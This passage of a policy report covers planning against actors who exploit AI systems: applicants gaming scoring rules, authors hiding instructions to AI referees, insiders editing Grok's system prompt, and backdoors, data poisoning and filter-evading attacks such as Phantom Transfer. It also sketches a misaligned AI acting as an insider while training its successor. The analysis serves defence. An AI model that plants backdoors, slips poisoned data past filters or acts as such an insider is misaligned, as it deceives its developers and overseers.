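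Scanning papers for hidden text will miss some authors who game an AI reviewer. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, shows that rewording an abstract can raise a paper's scores without changing the science. The most effective version worked about 38% of the time and cost about $1 per paper. The published gains are for two smaller models, so stronger reviewers may be harder to fool. But Gal found that the rewording was hard to tell from ordinary editing, which makes it difficult to ban.

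### Gaming and real improvement

A student who knows that an exam decides admission may study for it. In the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, Jury tries to judge the student as they were before they responded to the rule, so studying distorts the judgement as much as buying books and not reading them. A real school wouldn't see studying as a distortion, because a student who has studied knows more. Björkegren and colleagues leave such cases out of their model, which covers only behaviour that doesn't affect the quality the rule is meant to predict.

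Whether a change counts as gaming depends on what it does, rather than on why somebody makes it. A borrower who pays off a debt to get a better score becomes a safer borrower, but one who borrows from a cousin for a day to inflate a bank balance does not. Similarly, a hospital can improve its figures by treating patients sooner, or merely by recording the more serious of two possible diagnoses. In a survey that Björkegren and colleagues cite, people in Kenya and Tanzania named larger digital loans among their top five reasons for saving in mobile accounts. They were responding to a lender's rule, but the savings could also help them repay, so a lender that treated such saving as manipulation would be discouraging behaviour it wants.

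### Features, audits, secrecy and appeals

One remedy is to rely on features that are hard to fake. For example, a lender can ask an employer to confirm an applicant's income instead of counting text messages. But these features are often hard to change honestly too. Ten years at the same address is hard to fake, but a recent immigrant can't acquire it quickly, however reliable they are. A rule based on such features may resist gaming by giving people no way to improve their chances. Björkegren and colleagues also found in simulations that dropping every easily manipulated feature discarded useful information, and that giving those features less weight worked better.

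Retraining the model on recent data is a common alternative, but the model can keep switching between the same decision rules. In one of the researchers' simulations, people gamed the most informative feature, so the retrained model gave it little weight. People then stopped gaming it, the feature became informative again, and the next retraining restored its weight. The model was still alternating after 1,000 rounds.

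Audits can deter false claims without raising the pass mark for everyone. Suppose the lender keeps the mark at 600 and thoroughly checks a random third of the people who pass. Anyone caught faking points loses the loan and pays a $1,000 penalty. An applicant with a real score of 580 who spends $200 to fake the missing 20 points has a two-thirds chance of keeping a $500 loan and a one-third chance of paying the penalty, for an average loss of $200. Even someone who needed only one point would lose about $10 on average, so nobody who cares only about money has a reason to cheat.

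The "missing lever" in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) is this risk of an audit, but audits have limits. If the applicant has broken no rule, the lender can refuse the loan but can't fairly charge a penalty. Without the penalty, it would have to check more than 60% of applicants to deter the person with 580. Auditors also make mistakes, so an audit should come with a right to reply. If auditors wrongly accuse 1% of the honest people they check, about one honest borrower in 300 loses the loan and pays $1,000.

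Audits can help even when they miss many cases. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* analyses a model in which human referees can pass papers to an AI reviewer that takes little effort to use but reviews poorly. When the chance of detection is moderate, only authors with weak papers risk hiding instructions to the AI in them. A referee who finds such an instruction then has evidence that the paper is weak, and referees have a reason to read some papers themselves. This result is theoretical and applies only when the AI's reviews are poor.

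Secrecy seems to be the easiest remedy, and in Kenya it worked in the short term. When the app didn't disclose its rule, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction. But people faced each challenge for only a week, and a determined fraudster has longer to learn. Björkegren and colleagues describe one who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day. Hardt and colleagues likewise warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

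Secrecy is also unfair to honest people. Those who can pay a consultant, or who know somebody at the lender, may learn the rule while others have to guess. Someone turned down because of a mistake in their records can't tell what to correct. European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, so lenders there may not be allowed to keep the rule secret. A lender could disclose which features count and what would improve a score, while keeping secret how it selects people for audits. Auditing people at random is better than adding randomness to the rule, because applicants still know how the lender will judge them.

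Some people will still get the wrong decision, so they need a way to appeal to a person who can consider new evidence and overturn the result. For example, an applicant who deserved the loan but couldn't afford to game the score could show rent receipts that the model didn't use. The lender also learns from appeals about mistakes it would otherwise miss, because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. People can game appeals too, and the process favours those with time and confidence. The lender can reduce this advantage by keeping the process short and reviewing the cases of a random sample of rejected applicants who didn't appeal.

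### Treating applicants as opponents

One could reasonably object to including any of these people in a plan about opponents. A borrower did not choose to have a model judge them, and may only want it to reach the right answer. If a woman who always repays her debts scores 580 because she shares a phone with her sister, and she pays $200 to gain 20 points, the lender makes a better decision than it otherwise would. Calling her a threat blames her for the model's mistake. Penalties can also fall on people who have done nothing unusual. A journal that punished authors for polishing their abstracts would probably catch many who were writing in a second language.

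A developer can't ignore gaming, though, because it can harm other applicants. If the lender raises the pass mark to keep out people with inflated scores, the woman's equally reliable neighbour, who scores 620 and wouldn't buy points, no longer gets a loan. The lender has to protect its decisions without assuming that everyone who responds to the rule is cheating.

The lender can match its response to what people do. Forged documents and hidden instructions justify a penalty, once the person has had a chance to explain. Legal gaming is mainly a reason to repair the rule, since anyone who understood the rule might do the same. In the planning register, the lender could list a fraud ring and an applicant who forges payslips as actors. It should record ordinary applicants as people the system is meant to serve, and count honest applicants the system wrongly rejects as part of the harm.

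## Insiders, owners and suppliers

Insiders are people whose job or ownership gives them legitimate access to an AI system's training, settings or operation. At a lender, for example, an engineer can change the model and the owner can decide what it is for, while a borrower can change only the information the model receives about them. Insiders can add examples to the training data, replace the weights, or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each request. Companies that supply the developer with data or models can do some of the same things from outside.

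Most safeguards against outsiders don't work on insiders. An engineer who can switch off a classifier, for example, doesn't need a jailbreak. Senior insiders may also be able to edit the plan. A manager who wants the shopping assistant to rank products by commission could take the company's managers off the register, or redefine misbehaviour to exclude this. Developers therefore need a separate plan for insiders, and it should be kept by someone those insiders can't overrule.

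The values in the decision rule, *pV* − *C* − *qL*, are also different for an insider. Suppose a seller offers an employee $20,000 to favour its products in the assistant's rankings. The employee has a 90% chance of success, almost no costs, and a 5% chance of getting caught and losing a job worth $150,000. The expected profit is $10,500. If better records raise the chance of getting caught to 20%, the employee expects to lose $12,000. If an owner orders the same change, the staff will certainly know who gave the order, but the penalty may be zero because nobody in the company can dismiss the owner.

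### Grievance, ideology, recruitment and money

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused a doctoral intern of sabotaging the training of an AI model. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance said the intern, unhappy with how the company allocated resources, had tampered with a project's code in June and July. The company fired the intern in August, then sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. It said the tampering had interfered with one research project but no commercial ones. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) adds that the company said a rumour about 8,000 processors and millions of dollars in losses was exaggerated.

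These are one side's allegations, and a company has reasons to play down a security failure in public. If they are broadly right, an intern had enough access to disrupt a training project for weeks. A manager who suspected only the weakest staff would also have missed the intern. Xu (2024) reports in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award* that the intern co-wrote a paper with ByteDance's commercial technology department that won a prize at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

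Grievance is the motive an employer has the best chance of removing, since an employee who feels cheated of computing time may complain before doing any harm. Ideology is harder to notice. If some supporters of Poison Fountain work for AI companies, as reported, they have good reason to behave like contented employees. Someone recruited by a foreign state may have no strong views about AI. They might be in debt or facing blackmail. The state can supply the expertise, so the recruit needs only access. An employee who takes a seller's bribe is in much the same position.

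### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users on his social network, X. In February 2025 somebody changed its system prompt so that it would not name Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

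In May, Grok began bringing up theories about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had caused this and that it had reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but somebody had got round it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three remedies that xAI promised:

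- publishing Grok's system prompts on the software site GitHub, where anyone could comment on each change
- adding checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without a review
- setting up a team to watch at all hours for bad answers that automated systems missed

xAI's published prompts soon turned out to be incomplete. In July, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI's explanation quoted a line from the system prompt about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line was not in the prompts xAI had published. He thought the company was updating the public copy by hand, and recommended software that would publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

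The same month, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the company's explanation that the model, when asked for its opinion, inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk. xAI changed the prompt to stop this. If the explanation is right, no insider had told Grok to consult Musk, so a control that only looked for suspicious edits would have missed the problem.

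Musk has also changed Grok openly. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns (WUSF, 2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under each of its successive system prompts. By 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An owner can evidently push many of a model's answers in a chosen direction without controlling all of them.

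xAI described the February and May edits as breaches of its rules, and a properly enforced review could have stopped them. Review would not have stopped the overnight fix, because Musk was entitled to order it. Whether such a change counts as misbehaviour depends largely on what the company has told its users. Newspapers have owners with opinions, and readers can allow for them. Musk has promised "political neutrality", so a user who relies on Grok to settle an argument has no reason to make that allowance.

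xAI may look worse than its competitors partly because outsiders can see more of what it does. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was regularly publishing its prompts by November of that year, while Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems. The New York Times could not have tested Grok's old prompts without having them.

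### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Nobody can read a model's weights the way a colleague can read a system prompt. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider what someone could hide in the weights. The simplest attack is sabotage, which makes a model less capable and usually shows up in performance tests. In what they call subversion, the model works for the attacker. The mildest form of subversion is a general political bias, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase or signs that it is writing code for the US government. A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger and would look for ways to serve the attacker in whatever it was doing. Banerjee and Aarne think current models can't do this but may be able to soon.

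They identify four kinds of attacker.

| Actor | Motive | Capability | Access | If caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Geopolitical competition, intelligence, sabotage | Very high, with few limits on budget | Hacking, recruited insiders, suppliers, deceiving staff | Diplomatic costs, perhaps sanctions |
| Insider | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | High, but limited to what one person can reach | Training data and infrastructure | Criminal prosecution |
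| Terrorist group | Political aims, military advantage | Moderate, short of money and expertise | Public data that developers collect | Military retaliation or prosecution |
| Misaligned AI | Goals that emerged during its training | Depends on the model | Training data and infrastructure | Retraining or retirement |

The last row is an AI agent that helps to train its successor. It has an insider's access, though it isn't a person or an organisation. For a similar reason, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) asked NIST to treat models as possible insiders.

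Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They leave out criminals, arguing that ransomware pays better for less work. That is plausible for a backdoor in a leading general-purpose model, though they concede that someone could buy a share and then bias a model in its favour. The shopping assistant's register should include criminals, because a small change to the rankings is worth money straight away and takes little skill.

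Executives are a particular concern because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence reviews of their own conduct. A chief executive could, for example, have a model secretly trained to favour the executive's interests in the advice it gives to millions of people. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly with the data and weights, and their actions attract less attention.

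An insider also has a large practical advantage over an outsider. The outsider has to publish poisoned documents and hope that a developer collects them. This can work: Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek's R1 model, after training on it, would drop its safety rules for people who knew how to ask. But if 250 documents are enough to create a backdoor, as in the experiment by Anthropic and its partners, and a filter catches 99.9% of them, the outsider must plant about 250,000. An insider who can add data after the filter needs only 250. (Even 250,000 documents would be less than 0.0003% of the training data of a very large model, if 250 are still enough at that size.)

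Insiders can also learn how the filters work and write data that gets past them. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, researchers told an AI judge exactly how they had poisoned a dataset and what behaviour they wanted to produce, but the judge still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In other experiments, models acquired a backdoor even though neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour appeared in the training data.

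Banerjee and Aarne therefore propose four layers of defence. The first is to secure the computers, data and weights so that nobody can secretly change them. The developer can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file does, and regularly check that the model in use matches the approved version. This detects weights that were swapped after approval. It doesn't help much during training, when the weights are supposed to change constantly, and it can't show that the approved version was free of tampering.

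The second layer is to audit the data by recording where each item came from, filtering it and logging every change. Developers can also plant known bad examples to see whether the filter still catches them. If it doesn't, an insider may have weakened it.

The third layer is to audit the finished model. Testers who can only ask questions are unlikely to find a backdoor, because they would have to guess the trigger. Those who can inspect the weights and the model's internal activity have a better chance. The fourth layer, AI control, restricts and monitors the model while it is in use, in case the other layers have failed.

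Banerjee and Aarne themselves describe all four as underdeveloped, and some have awkward side effects. For instance, if a developer divides its filtering staff into separate teams so that no ordinary employee understands the whole system, the work slows down and the few people who do understand it gain power.

### Suppliers of data and models

The company behind the shopping assistant would probably rent a model rather than train its own, and might pay a contractor to write examples of good recommendations. Someone at the model supplier or the contractor could then tamper with the assistant without appearing on the company's list of employees. A seller who couldn't bribe the company's engineers might find it easier to bribe the contractor's staff.

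Suppliers can also pass on a problem without knowing it. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. Banerjee and Aarne describe research on subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's text even though the text appears unrelated to the trait. This happens only when both models come from the same base model. Since inspecting the text would not be enough to catch the problem, the developer should also record which model wrote each example so that it can trace the data if the teacher later turns out to be compromised.

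Buyers can ask suppliers for records of who handled the data, although Banerjee and Aarne say that more research is needed on reliable ways to prove data hasn't been tampered with. Buyers who rent a model can ask for attestation, which is technical proof of which model and system prompt are in use. Attestation would have exposed Moonshot and DeepSeek when they secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude.

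A buyer with a lot at stake can use models from two developers to check each other. An insider at one company is unlikely to have access to the other's model. The check is weaker against poisoned web pages, since both developers may have collected the same ones.

### When the harm is the purpose

The controls described so far protect a developer's intentions from other people. They are useless against what Hoffmann calls harm by design, where the developer intends the harm. The AI Incident Database contains dozens of cases involving apps that make sexual images of people, overwhelmingly women and girls, without their consent. A perfectly enforced internal plan at such a company would only ensure that the app worked as its owners wanted. Hoffmann proposes prohibiting unacceptable uses like this.

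Some harmful systems are lawful, such as weapons that armed forces use within the laws of war. For these, Hoffmann recommends clear rules on when people may rely on the system, named individuals who answer for each decision, and an independent body with the power to investigate.

The more difficult cases involve a useful product with a harmful rule inside it. Hoffmann mentions accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search and recommendation algorithms to favour their own brands. The shopping assistant's managers would do something similar if they secretly ranked products by commission. Two engineers could approve, sign and log the change without anyone breaking a company rule.

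Outsiders often can't tell a rule like this from a mistake, because they don't see how the company made the decision. If the company has to log a reason for each change to the rankings, an investigator may later find the entry "raise commission income". Managers who know this may write a vaguer reason or reconsider the change.

### What each control stops

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
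|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | One employee changing data, prompts or weights alone | Two people working together, or a boss who instructs both |
| Signed and logged changes | Secret swaps of an approved model or prompt, and later denials of responsibility | Harmful changes that somebody properly approved |
| Restricted access to weights | Most staff, and anyone who steals their passwords, copying or altering the model | The few people who keep access, and anyone who edits only the prompt |
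| Published instructions | Hidden orders in the system prompt | Bias from training, and prompts that the company doesn't publish |
| Protected reporting | Managers relying on the silence of their staff | Misconduct that no employee notices |
| Outside audit | Insiders judging their own work | Changes made after the audit, or in places the auditors couldn't look |

Two-person approval is much safer when software assigns the approver at random than when the engineer making the change chooses one. Suppose 20 engineers can approve changes, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of being willing to help with tampering. With random assignment, a dishonest engineer has a 0.5% chance of getting an accomplice. If the engineer can choose among the other 19, there is about a 9% chance that at least one of them would help. The software should also block any change that lacks a second signature. xAI had a review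 process in May 2025, but an employee could evidently install a prompt without completing it.

Strict approval rules can delay an urgent repair, such as removing a prompt that is making a chatbot abusive. The company could let one person restore an earlier approved version at any time, but still require two people to approve anything new.

Protected reporting is the only control in the table that relies on people who may know what their managers are doing and why. Suppose ten engineers know about a dishonest ranking rule and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. If protection from dismissal raises each engineer's chance to 15%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 80%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real numbers would differ, but a small change in how safe people feel can have a large effect on whether a secret gets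 out.

A lawsuit against xAI shows why staff may not feel safe raising concerns. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports an engineer's claim that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok, including its safety and discriminatory bias. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the engineer, Devin Kim, left in September 2025, and that he says in his complaint that he had worked on reassessing Grok's political bias after it compared itself to Hitler. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that he testified about Grok's risks at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026. Kim's account of the dismissal is an allegation, but anyone paid by an owner to measure that owner's influence on a model has a reason to soften the results. Staff need to be able to report to somebody outside that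 chain of command, and the company should have to justify any later dismissal to that person.

### Who can hold a chief executive to the plan

A board of directors is the obvious check on a chief executive because it can dismiss them and demand confidential records. It can also require the head of security to report to it directly, so that bad news about the chief executive doesn't have to go through them. This works only if the directors are independent. An owner with most of the votes can usually replace them, and directors who depend on management for information may learn very little. Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron and Theranos, which both had boards, as warnings about concentrated power.

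Regulators don't depend on the owner's goodwill. They are strongest where the law already defines the wrong, as competition law does when a dominant marketplace favours its own products. They are much weaker on political bias. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to test for it, but admit that people disagree about what "neutral" means and that official assessments could easily become political. A government that can punish companies for biased chatbots could use that power to make them favour its own views.

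Their main proposals rely on the government as a customer. NIST would write voluntary security standards, which agencies could then look for when they buy AI systems. Official red teams would start by testing one or two volunteer companies, and by the third year the tests could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. A customer of that size can insist on seeing logs and approvals. The draft levels of protection seem less suited to stopping a chief executive, who can order staff to switch off the protections and so may be harder to stop than attackers at either the lowest or the highest level. The lowest level covers insiders and criminal gangs with up to $1 million to spend, and the highest covers states that can assign 1,000 people to an operation.

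Individual customers have less influence. They can leave, but first they have to notice the problem, and a free user of Grok can't negotiate over its system prompt. Some will like a chatbot that shares its owner's politics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says that people on X were using Grok to settle arguments, and the side it favours has little reason to complain.

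Auditors can examine weights, logs and data that customers never see, but a company that hires its own auditor can limit what the auditor looks at, keep the findings private and choose someone else next year. An audit is much more useful when a board, a regulator or a large customer appoints the auditor and receives the findings directly. The auditor can establish what happened but cannot make a chief executive stop misusing the system.

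The best safeguard depends on who controls the company. If the directors are independent, the plan should rely first on the board, which can act before any harm occurs and without proving that anyone broke the law. If the chief executive also controls the votes, the plan needs at least one enforcer outside the company. For example, the shopping assistant's owners could publish a promise that commission never affects rankings, and give a large retail partner the right to send in an auditor and to end its contract if the promise is false. The owners could still break the promise, but the partner could decide for itself whether to act.

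## What the written plan contains

By this stage the developer of the shopping assistant has a register of actors and rough estimates of what they could do, and has chosen safeguards. The written plan records who will install each safeguard and by when, what evidence would show that it works, and what the company will do if it doesn't.

NIST's draft guide splits this planning into two practices. Under Practice 2.1, the developer matches each risky capability to safeguards and justifies the choice. Practice 2.2 covers organisational matters, including resources, deadlines and how the company will decide whether to release the system. A developer who follows only Practice 2.1 may choose good safeguards but leave nobody enough time to build them.

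### The parts and the reasons for them

Each entry starts with an actor and its incentive. If an engineer later finds an approval step annoying, they can see which fraud it is meant to stop before they remove it.

The entry then describes the behaviour to prevent, precisely enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it happened. For example, "The assistant never pays an unverified shop without the user's approval" is specific enough to check, whereas "The assistant should resist manipulation" is too vague.

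The plan then sets out the safeguards and the evidence that they are sufficient. NIST asks developers to compare the costs and benefits of safeguards, to consider how much risk the organisation tolerates, and to have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. Before running any tests, the team should decide what result would be good enough, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever it got.

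Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains a goal written in this way. In February 2026 the company set out to build a method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that would match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It set a target date of 1 January 2027, explained how it would make the comparison, and said it was moderately confident of succeeding. It reported finishing on 6 October. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but outsiders can at least compare it with the stated goal.

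Every safeguard also needs one person in charge, with a deputy, a budget and the authority to act. If three teams share responsibility for checking shops, each may assume that another is doing it. Readers can tell from the resources and dates in the plan whether that person's job is realistic.

Signs that an actor is active are useful only if somebody looks for them and knows when to react. Suppose the company normally gets four complaints a week about goods that never arrived, and the complaints are independent of one another. If the owner investigates whenever there are eight or more in a week, chance alone will cause a false alarm about every 20 weeks. Waiting for 12 would cut false alarms to about one in 20 years, but a small fraud could then run for months uninvestigated. Eight is probably the better choice, since an investigation costs the company little.

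The remaining parts deal with the possibility that the safeguards fail. NIST asks for concrete steps to take if later measurements suggest that the safeguards are inadequate. The plan therefore needs a response to incidents, a statement of the risk that remains with the safeguards in place (the residual risk), and conditions for delaying or withdrawing the system.

### Containing an incident

In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to find out why an AI system went wrong. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before release, setting out what to do with the system while investigators look for the cause.

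Suppose fake shops are costing customers $4,000 a day and the investigation takes 15 days. Leaving the assistant alone would cost customers $60,000. Switching off all payments would cost the company $22,500 if it earns $1,500 a day in commission. Stopping payments only to shops less than 90 days old might cost $200 a day, or $3,000 in total. This last measure is by far the cheapest, but it works only if the fraud depends on new shops and engineers have built the switch beforehand, so the plan should keep the option of switching off all payments in reserve.

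Responders often won't know at first whether anyone attacked the system. In-Q-Tel analysed 169 incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found no attacker in 95% of them. Containment should therefore depend on what the assistant is doing, so that responders can stop the payments without first establishing a motive.

Brennen lists nine topics for an incident response policy. Four cover who takes part, who makes decisions during the incident, who is accountable, and who revises the policy later. The other five cover how to rank incidents by urgency, how to reproduce them, how to preserve evidence, what to tell people, and when to watch an attacker rather than intervene.

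Watching a fraud group can reveal its other shops, but customers may lose money in the meantime. The shopping assistant's payment program could reduce these losses by holding suspicious payments for a day or two, but the group would eventually notice that no money was arriving.

Responders should quickly save the page exactly as the assistant received it, along with the prompt, the model version and the logs, because a seller can delete hidden text within minutes and a supplier may update the model. They should also record who has handled the copies. Otherwise the company may be unable to reproduce the attack, or to justify a penalty when the seller appeals.

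OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar process. Staff establish the cause, scope and impact of an incident, fix the underlying problem, and work out whether the law requires a report and by when. NIST advises developers who can't reduce access to a model, for instance because they have published its weights, to plan how an incident will change what they build and release next.

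### Legal duties

Most of the law on such plans deals either with important decisions about people or with catastrophes. The shopping assistant falls between the two.

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to assess the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change what they do by exploiting weaknesses, for instance by poisoning training data. Systems that assess whether people should get loans are generally high-risk, so the lender discussed earlier would have both duties. The Act does not list shopping assistants as high-risk. Article 15's wording fits outsiders better than owners or engineers who have permission to change the model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties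 for high-risk systems, so developers need to check which date now applies.

The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to comply. OpenAI wrote its framework partly as the public summary that the code calls for. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and "harmful manipulation". The last means using a model to manipulate people, for example in an election, which counts as misuse in this report.

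OpenAI's framework also serves as the document required by California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). It sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release, and no Californian law yet requires an outside audit. In September the governor told state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory verification and "kill switches". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a law that California is still working out how to implement.

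New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish and follow similar frameworks from 1 January 2027, as Davis Polk explains. The final version also requires disclosures about ownership, so outsiders will learn a little about owners, whom most plans leave out. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that a "large" developer now means one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as in California. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to change its behaviour, though damage to its reputation may matter more.

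Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws could lose much of their force if Congress passes a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft in June.

None of these state laws was written to address the fake-shop group. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, harm is severe when a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. At $10,000 a shop, the group would need 100,000 successes in one incident to reach the loss threshold.

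### Actors in the company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers different actors depending on what the company's models can do. If a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make known chemical or biological weapons, the policy calls for protection against individuals and small teams. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons, the relevant actors are teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Once AI can dramatically speed up AI research itself, the relevant actors include groups backed by leading states, as well as malicious insiders "up to and including the company's CEO".

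This is a large change from May 2025, when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was then applying. It argued that many people might get dangerous help through a jailbreak, but few employees could steal the model. That argument was reasonable when the concern was novices making weapons, but it is much less so for a model that could transform research for whoever controlled it.

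The new protection against insiders is part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and by AI systems. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic said it had already met the research threshold, judging by the models it expects and its overall rate of progress rather than by what current models had done.

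Regulation can lead a company to plan for another kind of actor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is still in use, leaves out persuasion, but the company's governance framework includes it, probably because the EU code does. OpenAI calls its approach to persuasion exploratory and expects to rely on monitoring after release, so it gives propagandists much less attention than people who want to build bombs.

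Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The April update also strengthened security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But Google requires safeguards against misuse only before releasing a model to outsiders, not before using it internally, so the safeguards need not stop an employee who asks an in-house model for help with a cyberattack.

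| Law or framework | Status in December 2026 | Main actors covered | Main actors left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Adopted in 2024; start dates under revision | People who foreseeably misuse high-risk systems; outsiders who manipulate them | Anyone targeting a system that isn't high-risk; insiders (under Article 15) |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | People who could use the most powerful models to cause very large harms; insiders | Small-scale fraudsters, sellers and applicants |
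| California's SB 53 | In force | People who could use frontier models to cause catastrophes | The same groups, and anyone targeting smaller developers' models |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with disclosure of owners | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Current | Novices, skilled teams, states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Sellers, applicants, and criminals whose harm falls short of catastrophe |
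| OpenAI | Current | Novices and experts seeking weapons, cyberattackers, propagandists (exploratory), insiders | Sellers, applicants and small-scale fraudsters |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Current | People seeking weapons, cyberattackers, propagandists, and thieves of model weights | Sellers, applicants, and staff who misuse a model internally |

The companies deal with some of the missing actors elsewhere. For example, Anthropic has a separate usage policy, and all three companies ban fraudsters. But the makers of the shopping assistant can't copy any of these documents and expect it to cover a seller who uses hidden text.

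### Accepting the risk that remains

Somebody has to decide that the company can accept the residual risk. NIST asks for the basis of this decision in writing. The plan should also name the person who made the decision, because the people who gain from a launch rarely bear the losses if it goes badly.

OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning, a practice worth copying. The shopping assistant's company might accept the risk from fake shops because a convincing one still costs $800 to build. If free software later cuts the cost to $50, anyone reading the plan can see that the decision needs to be reviewed.

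At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk is acceptable, then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI poses similar risks anyway. That exception is sensible, but the chief executive still normally decides on risks that include their own misconduct. A plan should have somebody else decide on those risks.

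Google may also consider that similar models with few safeguards are already available. The analysis of Google's update criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

The companies also differ on when they would hold a model back. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk until it has added enough safeguards, though OpenAI decides what is acceptable. Anthropic's first policy promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The February 2026 version dropped this promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

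Anthropic now commits to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors in highly capable models, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither condition is met if it has close rivals and one of them is careless, which may well be the most dangerous situation. Outsiders would also struggle to check Anthropic's judgement of its rivals. The policy leaves the company free to pause at other times. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down.

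The argument about rivals is weak for a shopping assistant. If the company switches off payments while it fixes a weakness, its customers stop losing money through its product, whatever other companies do. The company can therefore set conditions that depend only on its own tests and losses. NIST also suggests intermediate options, such as releasing to fewer people, adding safeguards first, or taking more time to measure the risk.

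### A plan for three actors

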